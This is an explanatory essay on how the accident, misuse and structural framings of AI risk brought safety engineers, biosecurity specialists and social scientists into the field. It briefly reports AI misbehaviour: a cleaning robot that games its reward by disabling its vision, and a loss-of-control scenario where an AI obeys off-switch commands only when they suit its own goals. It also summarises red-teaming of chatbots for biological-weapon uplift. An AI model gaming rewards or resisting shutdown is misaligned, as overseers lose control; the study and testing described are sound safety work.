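# How the accident, misuse and structural framings of AI risk brought different disciplines into the field

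## The three categories and the claim about who they brought in

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by cause, most commonly into three categories. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in ways their makers and users did not intend. Misuse is harm from people who deliberately use AI for unethical or malicious purposes. Structural risks are harms that arise from incentives, competition or institutions, and that nobody could prevent by changing the behaviour of one person or system. Researchers and funders have used the first two categories since about 2016, and the third since 2019. Each category is also a framing, a way of describing a problem that treats certain causes, remedies and experts as the relevant ones. The study of AI risk now includes safety engineers, biologists, security specialists, political scientists and economists. One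 explanation is that each framing drew in the people whose methods suited it.

A self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something is the standard example of an accident. A fraudster who fakes a voice with AI to get a victim's password is an example of misuse. Structural risk is harder to picture because no single event causes the harm. For example, AI makes personal data easier to collect, share and sell, so every shop and app has a reason to gather a little more of it, and a firm that holds back loses ground to its competitors. After some years people have much less privacy, although no program malfunctioned and no firm set out to hurt anyone.

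Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), two political scientists attached to the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, gave a rule of thumb for telling the three apart in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the national-security site Lawfare. Their rule is to ask whose behaviour would have to change. Preventing misuse means changing the malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and preventing an accident means changing the engineer's competence or caution. With a structural risk, changing any one agent does little to reduce the danger. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, later made the same point with the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl and climate change, though no one person or group could fairly be blamed for either.

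The labels have since changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and warns that these categories can overlap and do not cover everything. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps misuse and structural risks but splits accidents into "misalignment", where the AI knowingly does what its developer did not intend, and "mistakes", where it causes harm without realising. The company's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks often each need their own remedy.

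### From two categories to three

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) would make AI a priority. He listed "misuse risks", "accident risks" and a third group, "other risks", which would come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality. He expected to give this third group less attention because he thought these risks would develop gradually, would probably do less extreme damage and already had more people working on them. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk by Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, instead divided the subject into misalignment risks and "strategic" risks, which concern how influential actors will react to advanced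 AI. But the division into accident and misuse prevailed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) distinguished intentional harm, its subject, from the unintended harm that AI safety researchers studied. It explicitly excluded threats that arise between non-malicious actors, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety. Within weeks Avin was teaching the division to students. Avin (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a Cambridge lecture from 1 March of that year, drew a grid with columns for accidents and malicious use and rows for the near and long term. The cell for long-term malicious use had a sad-face emoticon in place of a reading, and Avin put race dynamics there because the grid had no better place for them.

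In February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the split between accidents and misuse "a prevailing approach in the field" and added a third category, structural risk. Others had already identified much of what it covered. Karnofsky had set much the same things aside in 2016, and Brundage and colleagues had called them real, important and urgent while declining to cover them. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides, lists eight structural sources of risk, including unclear responsibility and competitive incentives, and gives the same eight near the start as reasons why governing AI will be hard. The new category was therefore partly an existing account of why governance is difficult, now presented to people who thought in terms of accidents and misuse. The category remained in use. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), a legal article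 about a draft EU law, describes the range of things that can go wrong with AI as "accident, misuse, and structural risks" and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's Lawfare article for the last of them.

### The claim about experts

Zwetsloot and Dafoe closed with recommendations, the first of which was to expand the group of people who think about AI policy. They observed that those focused on misuse wanted to learn from experts in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, where the same technology can serve beneficial and harmful purposes. Those focused on accidents looked to machine-learning scientists and engineers, and many initiatives also included ethicists. To understand structural risks, they argued, the field also needed historians and social scientists, since many of them study for a living how wars, segregation or climate change can happen even if nobody wanted them.

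Zwetsloot and Dafoe described whom the accident and misuse camps looked to for help. For the structural camp, they were themselves asking social scientists to help. As of early 2019, they thought social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, with some exceptions, above all in economics. The passage therefore doesn't show that the accident framing brought in engineers, the misuse framing biosecurity and security people, and the structural framing political scientists and economists.

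Both of them were political scientists already working on AI, so the structural framing cannot be what brought them into the field. Rob Wiblin, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced Dafoe as a social scientist who had studied great-power conflict before founding the Oxford centre and later moving to Google DeepMind. This proves little about those who came later, since the first people from a discipline may well have entered the field in a different way from the rest.

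### How a framing could bring people in

One way a framing can bring in a discipline is by identifying a task for which the discipline already has methods. Computer-security researchers can do little with a warning that AI might "go wrong", but they have methods they can apply if the concern is that attackers will use and subvert AI systems. These include red-teaming, in which experts play the adversary to find weaknesses, and responsible disclosure of what they find. Brundage and colleagues recommended importing such methods. Karnofsky had made a similar argument about accidents, writing that work on specific technical problems would help build a community of people concerned with AI risk, and that building one would be difficult without such problems.

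The best evidence that this kind of fit moves researchers comes from outside AI. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on chosen topics, and found that getting a scientist to shift direction even slightly takes a substantial sum. The topic's closeness to the scientist's earlier work mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest one percent of matches did roughly 100 times as much to make a scientist pursue the offer as being at the 80th percentile. If AI risk works in the same way, describing it as part of someone's existing specialism should do more than a grant to bring them in. I would not rely on the number, though, because it concerns biomedical researchers with a record of past work, and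 many people who took up AI risk were students who had no specialism yet.

A framing could also make the subject respectable. In 2016 and 2017 a machine-learning researcher who talked about AI catastrophe risked sounding like a crank. Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, proposed that people concerned about safety should speak less of "AI risk" and more of "AI accidents", in the hope of a calmer conversation with sceptics. But inattention may have kept more researchers out than stigma did. Karnofsky's team had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers, seeking out likely critics, and had held 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. However, a few prominent people whom the team suspected of being very sceptical had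 declined to talk, which weakens this evidence considerably.

The last route is through money and jobs, since funders who think in categories also give by category. Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes support for technical research to reduce accidents and, separately, for strategic and policy work to prepare society for advanced AI. Karnofsky's plans included fellowships to increase the number of people who knew both the technology and its risks. In 2020 Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of research on AI governance (the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI) came from attracting expertise, conferring prestige and contacts, and training and placing junior researchers, rather than from the written findings. On that view, a research grant is largely a way to recruit people.

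The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a theory in 2005 that covers most of this. They argued that a new intellectual movement is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding and jobs, places where members can spend time with potential recruits, and ideas framed to resonate with the concerns of the field they want to win over. High-status backers with a grievance against the prevailing view help it to start. Frickel and Gross offered these propositions as a starting point, based on case studies rather than a systematic survey. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-risk organisation. Frickel's summary was that new ideas are necessary but do not explain success by themselves, which is a reason not to credit the three categories alone with building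 the field.

### The rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

The simplest rival explanation is that AI improved and people noticed. Brundage and colleagues reported that in about five years the best image-recognition systems went from labelling roughly 70% of test pictures correctly to 98%, passing the human score of 95%. Governments followed, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted nearly 20 national AI plans by early 2019. Scholars of war or labour markets hardly needed a taxonomy to see that AI was becoming important. Eight months before the Lawfare article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discussed AI's indirect effects on the balance of power, with coal and oil as precedents.

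Another explanation is that people brought in their friends. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists career advising, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as the ways the community's ideas spread. The same people also worked on several of the main publications. Dafoe was an author of both the 2018 malicious-use report and the 2019 structural article, and four of the seven colleagues thanked by name in the article (Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel and Michael Page) had also worked on the report. Another of the report's 26 authors was Dario Amodei, lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that became the standard reference on accidents. The three framings came out of one overlapping circle of people, and a newcomer may have joined the circle first and picked up the vocabulary afterwards.

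Funding is a rival explanation that is hard to separate from framing, because a framing could work through funding. If a funder paid for work on accidents because its plan had a category for them, the framing was partly responsible for bringing those researchers in. If the funder would have paid the same people anyway, and they put the fashionable word in the application, the framing made no difference.

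Dates of entry are the most useful evidence. If the framings drew disciplines in, the disciplines should have arrived at different times, each after its own framing appeared, and worked on the topics that framing named. If advances in capabilities drew them in, most should have become active at about the same time, after the same breakthroughs. Early arrivals such as the CNAS group count against the framing explanation for structural risk, but they do not settle the matter, because the framing might still have sped up an entry that had already begun. A change in the rate of entry after the framing appeared would be evidence that it did.

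People's own accounts of why they entered a field are useful but easy to over-trust. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewed 21 biomedical scientists, and almost all of them mentioned chance. They also mentioned collaborators, flexible funders and sudden demands from their institutions, as when malaria researchers had to move to COVID. Few people would say unprompted that the way a problem was described had changed their career, so interviews probably understate the effect of framing. The nearest equivalent in this field is a 2020 survey that Eli Rose ran for Open Philanthropy, which asked detailed questions about respondents' life stories and the organisations that had influenced them. Its respondents were doing or considering work aimed at the long-term future, and Rose concentrated on those likely to have been influenced fairly recently. The survey can show how that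 community found its members, but it is a poor guide to why a professor of international relations or a virologist started reading about AI.

Funding records would help most if we also checked whether each grant came before the recipient's first work on AI, and whether the call for proposals used the category's language. Myers's result suggests that moving established scientists to a new subject is expensive, so if money was the main cause, the newcomers should be mostly young people taking up new posts, with few senior specialists changing course. Economics is a useful comparison. Zwetsloot and Dafoe singled it out as already paying attention in 2019, before their category had had time to have any effect, and its natural subject, the effect of automation on jobs and inequality, was the one Karnofsky had given the lowest priority.

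## Accident framing and safety engineering

In June 2016, a month after Karnofsky published his list of AI risks, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the accident category its technical content. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. The researchers thanked Karnofsky and Dewey for discussions, so they were already talking to the funder. Most public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. The researchers thought these scenarios were unnecessary and made the discussion speculative. They preferred to start from faults they could study in existing machine-learning systems, and they expected those faults to matter more as AI took on more important work.

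### Five problems for machine-learning researchers

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. The robot then knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or, if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, disables its own vision (reward hacking). Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight). Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and a robot that learned its habits in an office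 may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested solutions and explained where each might fall short, which is useful to researchers looking for a project. To limit side effects, a robot could be penalised for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but it would then also try to stop other people from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, although "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Another option is to penalise influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely the robot's actions determine the future. However, a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count for only one bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone.

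This programme did not require safety engineers. In a short passage on related work, Amodei and colleagues credited specialists in cyber-physical systems (software that interacts with the physical world) with formally verifying the whole US federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, which means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified. They added that these specialists had not looked much at modern machine learning, where such proofs are often infeasible. They mentioned privacy, fairness, security, abuse and economic policy as neighbouring subjects but left them to others.

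### "AI accidents" as a phrase for policymakers

Sharkey's 2017 proposal to speak of "AI accidents" took its definition of the term from this paper. Sharkey argued that accidents form a continuous scale, from racist algorithms and the 2010 "Flash Crash" on the US stock market up to a superintelligence with a badly written objective. People who doubt the superintelligence scenario can still agree to work on the others. Officials who might fear ridicule for raising human extinction could put accidents on an agenda instead. The term also matches how engineers already talk, since they speak of preventing bridge collapses rather than of "bridge risk".

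Readers who commented on the proposal objected that it gained appeal by giving up precision. AI researchers already worried about accidents in the narrow sense, such as self-driving car crashes, so they might agree to prevent "AI accidents" without accepting anything about advanced AI. One commenter expected computer science departments to relabel ordinary work as accident prevention once funding appeared, as chemists had relabelled theirs as nanotechnology. Sharkey thought the risk was small and expected work on advanced AI to benefit overall from sharing a category with work that people respected. Another commenter thought the word misdescribed the danger, because an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that it would do damage while behaving normally and exactly as specified.

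This last objection has held up best. An article from about 2022 in HSToday, a homeland-security publication, puts misaligned objectives in a separate category from "misuse or accidents", on the grounds that a system that crashes needs a different remedy from one that pursues its objective exactly and causes harm. Google DeepMind later drew a similar distinction between misalignment and mistakes.

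The word "accident" still reached policymakers. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, describes three types of failure. A system fails on robustness when unusual inputs make it malfunction, on specification when it pursues something subtly different from what its designer wanted, and on assurance when people cannot adequately monitor or control it. The brief illustrates each type with invented scenarios. In one, driverless taxis that brake whenever they detect a face near the windscreen cause thousands of collisions after city buses start to carry Bruce Springsteen's portrait. The brief recommends shared records of accidents and near misses, more money for safety research, technical standards and testing, and international cooperation. It also lists competitive pressure as a condition that makes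 accidents more likely, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, but none of its four recommendations directly addresses that pressure.

Arnold and Toner thought AI developers could borrow many basic concepts from reliability engineering, which has long kept nuclear and chemical plants running safely through sensor failures and natural disasters. They warned that modern AI has too many possible states to test exhaustively. Specialists in system safety object more basically that reliability and safety are different properties.

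### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

A hypothetical hospital system gives painkillers after surgery. It has ten parts, including a pump, a breathing monitor, a patient record and an AI program that chooses the doses, and each part works correctly on 99.9% of days. If the system needs all ten parts and they fail independently, everything works on about 99.0% of days (0.999^10), and something breaks on roughly one day in a hundred. A reliability engineer would fit better parts or add duplicates. With parts that work on 99.99% of days, something would break on only about one day in a thousand.

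Suppose that nurses may also give a dose by hand, and that the patient record updates every ten minutes. A nurse gives a dose at 2:00. At 2:05 the program checks the record, finds no recent dose and gives another, and the patient stops breathing. The nurse followed the protocol, the record updated on schedule, and the program chose the right dose for the data it had. If this happens on one day in 2,000, then over 2,000 days the hospital has about twenty breakdowns and one double dose with the original parts, and about two breakdowns and still one double dose with the better parts. Many of the breakdowns were harmless, since a pump that stops and sounds an alarm is unreliable without being dangerous. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, show this as two overlapping circles, with some scenarios unreliable but not unsafe, some unsafe but not unreliable, and some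 both.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2023), a tutorial from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a real accident that destroyed a spacecraft. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a signal that meant "touchdown". The computer then switched off the engines, as instructed, while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system will sooner or later have a serious accident if it is both complex and tightly coupled, and that such accidents are in that sense "normal". In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot foresee. In a tightly coupled one, events follow each other too fast for anyone to step in. The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings,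 and the operators made consequential decisions based on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

A rival school studied "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with few accidents, and debated with Perrow's followers whether accidents are inevitable. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, accepted neither position. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticised both theories for, among other things, confusing reliability with safety. Her own approach, system safety, treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system, including its people and institutions, within safe limits. This makes accidents a design problem, a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow's.

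### Hazard analysis, step by step

Leveson's method for finding the dangerous states in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives working instructions. The method has four steps, and the invented hospital can illustrate all of them.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. Here the loss is a patient's death or injury, and the hazard is a patient with too much painkiller in the blood. The boundary takes in whatever the hospital can change. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain boundaries with a roofing firm, which can put up fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's.

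2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The program and the nurse both control the pump, the hospital's managers control the nurse's protocol, and a regulator sits above the managers. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback, such as the patient record.

3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. The method supplies four possibilities: the controller fails to give the command when it is needed, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it going for too long or too short a time. For "give a dose", one unsafe command is a dose that comes before the record shows what the nurse has done.

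4. They work out why a controller would do that. In this case the program's process model, meaning its stored picture of the patient, is out of date because the feedback arrives late. From this the analysts derive a constraint: the program must not give a dose until it has an up-to-date record of manual doses. The hospital could meet the constraint by locking the pump for ten minutes after every manual dose, which would probably cost less than ten better parts.

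The analysts did not need a probability at any step. That helps with new technology, for which nobody has failure statistics, but the hospital does not learn how often the double dose would happen or whether to fix it before some other hazard.

### Who brought the methods to AI

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that Dobbe cited as early as 2022, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real failures that fitted three of the five problems from 2016. For safe exploration they used a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 and Uber's fatal test drive of 2018. Tesla's system had the safety feature that a machine-learning researcher would have asked for, since the driver could override it at any moment. US investigators found that the driver had come to rely too much on the automation, and that Tesla's method of keeping drivers engaged did not work. For scalable oversight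 they used a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it drew on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice did not change when a new drug altered lung-cancer treatment on evidence from very few patients. A few hand-picked cases can show that the 2016 categories miss important causes, but not how often they do.

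Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) then turned seven lessons from Leveson's work into advice for AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, criticised the 2016 paper for looking mainly inside the AI component, at its objective, data and model. That focus misses causes outside the component, as in predictive policing. A developer can remove a measured bias from the model, but if officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests become training data and the bias returns.

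In the 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three AI systems: a linear model in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm in Canada that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their sources included monthly meetings with two insulin researchers over eight months and interviews with eight people who knew the image generators. They found that the four steps carry over to AI but need adapting where a model is opaque or its abilities are uncertain. They list four benefits for the analyst, including detecting hazards that build up from separate small issues and tracing a chain from each harm to somebody who could prevent it. Because the same people performed the analysis and judged its usefulness, the study is better evidence that the method is workable than that it beats the alternatives.

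Work on the most capable models followed in 2025. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) read the leading companies' safety frameworks and found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a published scenario in which a company uses an AI agent that it does not trust, and concluded that the method can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. To indicate the effort required, he cited a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months on service reliability, found defects whose early repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

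Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to compile prompts that help analysts see how people could lose control of an AI system. In one entry, about an off switch, the operator assumes that the AI shares the designer's goals, but it has other goals and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. The analysis covers one simple arrangement, in which a human controls a process that includes an AI. It leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves, and it does not try to solve alignment. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to do hazard analysis. The hazards it found include a model call that the tool never logs and a report that is emailed while validation errors remain. The project derived 29 principles for the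 tool, each tied to a specific check in its code.

How much of this applies to AI depends on whether AI is a new kind of component. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that much AI safety work wrongly treats AI as so novel that safety must be reinvented, and they reject all speculation about future superhuman systems. Barrett's group is more cautious. They observe that people are also inscrutable and sometimes deceptive, and that a chief executive controls an organisation that collectively knows far more than any one person. But they allow that an AI's speed, and the scale on which it could deceive, may make a qualitative difference. They consider it an open question whether the approach could work for an AI more capable than its controllers.

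### Safety cases

AI companies have adopted the safety case more than STPA. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Since 2024, AI researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable models, the UK AI Security Institute has run a research programme on them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks.

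Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think that the AI field borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, work on a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly come after development and argue that tests found no dangerous ability. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, they write, not because the test planes didn't crash. They also found one published template that supports a claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two, and an influential proposal to add "risk cases", which Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected. The danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that confirms a decision already made. The criticism seems fair as a description of the early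 proposals, although they were explicitly about deployment decisions, and a company with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it.

### Engineers who joined and researchers who borrowed

Judging by who wrote these works, AI and policy researchers mostly borrowed safety-engineering methods, and few practising engineers from aviation, nuclear power or medicine joined the field. All six founders of the accident agenda wrote from machine-learning groups or computer science universities, and Barrett's team wrote for an AI-governance taskforce. Medicine supplied more problems than researchers, and the insulin specialists Rismani consulted were machine-learning researchers. Affiliations are an imperfect guide, since someone with twenty years in aviation may now be listed under an AI-policy group. Engineers who certify machine learning in cars may also deal with AI accidents every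 day without considering themselves part of the AI-risk field.

The clearest arrivals are academics from system safety and safety assurance, such as Dobbe and the York group, who came largely as critics. They arrived from about 2020, some years after the accident framing, and addressed its founding paper by name, so the framing seems to have drawn them in, though mainly by giving them something to correct. They say the two communities remain apart. Dobbe wrote in 2022 that AI developers had yet to absorb the lessons of system safety. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to that year's International AI Safety Report, welcomed the report's mention of system safety but criticised the field's technical focus. In 2026 the York group was still asking for closer collaboration. These academics have an interest in promoting their discipline, but Mylius's reading of the companies'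 own frameworks supports their claim.

### Commercial pressure, adversaries and systems that work as designed

The accident framing in the 2016 paper leaves out the pressure to release a product early. System-safety scholars reply that their method covers this pressure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) holds that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* (Marais and Leveson) models the recurring ways in which organisations' own behaviour leads to accidents. Stringfellow's MIT thesis, *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010), extends hazard analysis to the pressures that push aerospace systems into high-risk operation. All of this work predates the accident framing, and none of it was about AI.

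Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the organisational argument to AI companies. Their title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had come to accept the seal damage they saw on earlier flights. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX they draw four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structures that keep warnings from the people in charge, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They find all four in AI companies, which design, run and enforce many of their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. They recommend giving safety teams the power to halt releases without being overridden by product managers.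 They acknowledge that three famous disasters can show how these mechanisms work but can't establish how often they end in failure.

Adversaries are harder to fit into safety engineering. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson defines an accident broadly enough to include intentional losses, and an analyst can treat an attacker as one more reason why a command goes wrong. But the York group points out that, in practice, safety and security have been separate specialisms with separate kinds of argument, and Barrett's team left malevolent people for later work.

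Harm can also come from a system that does what its owner wants. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, the algorithm underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. STPA could identify this problem if somebody lists unequal care as a loss in the first step. The result therefore depends on who takes part in the analysis, and Dobbe concedes that the method can "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships".

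The claim to cover organisations is most convincing for a company, or for an industry with a regulator, because the analyst can name the person or office that ought to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes further, recommending STPA for structural risks in general. But every step of STPA after the first assumes a controller, and Barrett and colleagues list systems with no single controller among the cases their work does not yet address. When companies in different countries race each other, an analyst can draw them all in one diagram, but no office above them has the authority to issue commands.

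## Misuse framing and biosecurity specialists

Safety engineers mostly study unintended harm, while biosecurity specialists try to stop people who want to cause outbreaks of disease. That made biosecurity specialists an obvious audience for the misuse framing, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in 2019 that people worried about AI misuse were already looking to biotechnology for lessons. The interest seems to have been mostly one-sided, though. Few biosecurity specialists worked on AI before 2022 and 2023, four or five years after the malicious-use report, and by then chatbots could answer questions about their subject.

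### From a drug-discovery paper to the Senate

An early warning came from chemistry in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for medicines, published "Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery". They had set their software to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed thousands, none of which they made. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, was a scholar of biological weapons, so the biosecurity field had some part in this from the start. But the software was a specialist's tool, and the result had little bearing on what an untrained person could do.

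Early in 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, approached Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy whose staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande (2023), later told the US Senate that the firm had been working with AI developers since February of that year. At about the same time Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues asked students without scientific training to spend an hour testing whether chatbots could help people like them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and offered advice. Emily Soice, Esvelt and others published the results that June in "Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?". The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do a harmful task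 with an AI system than with other tools.

In July, Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, told Congress that AI could soon be misused to "cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology" (Matsakis, 2023, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*). Four days earlier, leading AI companies had promised the White House that independent experts would test their systems for biosecurity risks before release.

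On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that listed easier access to biological weapons among the dangers. Nine days later Tom Inglesby (2023), director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described its biological provisions to a Senate subcommittee. Under the order, the national standards agency, NIST, would write guidance on red-teaming, developers of the most capable models would report their test results to the Commerce Department, and the White House science office would draw up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. On 6 December the Senate held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", for which Casagrande and another life-sciences specialist, Alexander Titus, wrote statements. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

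Improvements in AI explain these dates better than the misuse framing does. The misuse category had existed since 2016, but the burst of activity came in the year after ChatGPT's release. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), writing to NIST for the non-profit SecureBio, said that rapid progress in AI over the past year had led them to expand their technical team to study misuse. Gryphon joined because a customer contacted it.

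The framing probably had more influence on the customer. Amodei had helped write the malicious-use report in 2018 and already thought of AI as a dual-use technology, so his company knew which specialists to look for. Philanthropic grants for biosecurity work at the research organisation RAND may also have mattered.

### A field with its own methods

Biologists already had procedures for research that could help both doctors and attackers. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a CSET brief (Batalis, 2024), lists the American ones. Researchers who want federal money for certain risky experiments must weigh the benefits against the dangers and plan how to reduce the dangers, and their institution and the funding agency review the result. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government. An AI company deciding whether to release a model has to answer much the same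 questions about who could use it and what risks the benefits would justify.

Specialists in threat assessment also had a method of dividing an attack into stages and asking what knowledge, materials and skill each would take, and where an attacker would probably fail. An evaluator can then check, at each stage, whether a chatbot supplies something the attacker lacks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 list of accident problems, did not give virologists such a clear task.

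They also had a remedy in mind, which was for companies that make DNA to order to screen both orders and customers. Inglesby's centre, other biosecurity researchers and leaders of the DNA-synthesis industry had been calling for a framework that would require buyers to use companies that screen carefully. The executive order took up part of this, and Inglesby asked Congress to put a requirement into law. Concern about AI thus gave the field a new chance to promote a measure that it already wanted and that would also hinder an attacker who never used a chatbot. A sceptic could read this as opportunism, but one would also expect it if the specialists were right about where an attacker is easiest to stop.

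### How Gryphon tested the models

Gryphon's biologists wrote a rubric of several dozen questions, each about a gap in knowledge that would hold up an attacker at some stage. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, judged that the models could help with common laboratory problems at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

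How alarming it is that a model is right "at least sometimes" depends on who is using it. If a model gets a question right one time in five, somebody who asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing the right answer at least once (1 − 0.8^10). An expert may recognise it, but a beginner has no good way to choose among the ten answers. Errors also accumulate over a long project. If a model is right 80% of the time on each of eight steps, a person who trusts it throughout gets all eight right about 17% of the time (0.8^8). Casagrande himself suggested that errors might be too frequent for the models to support a scientific programme with many steps.

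To see whether this was changing, Gryphon worked with the developers to test versions that simulated the models from several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse, and Casagrande concluded that the next generation would make fewer of these mistakes. He wrote that the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier, and that models that could really aid misuse might already be on sale a year later. This comparison was the most informative part of the exercise, although it measured only how well the models answered questions, not what a person could do with the answers.

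Gryphon also held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to decide which kinds of misuse AI companies should prevent first. Their list included damage to ecosystems and the bioeconomy as well as weapons that infect people. Anthropic wanted the list so that it could train its models to refuse a wider range of requests.

Casagrande acknowledged that the red-teaming could not show whether the knowledge would be enough to make an attack possible, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. He told the Senate that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to find out.

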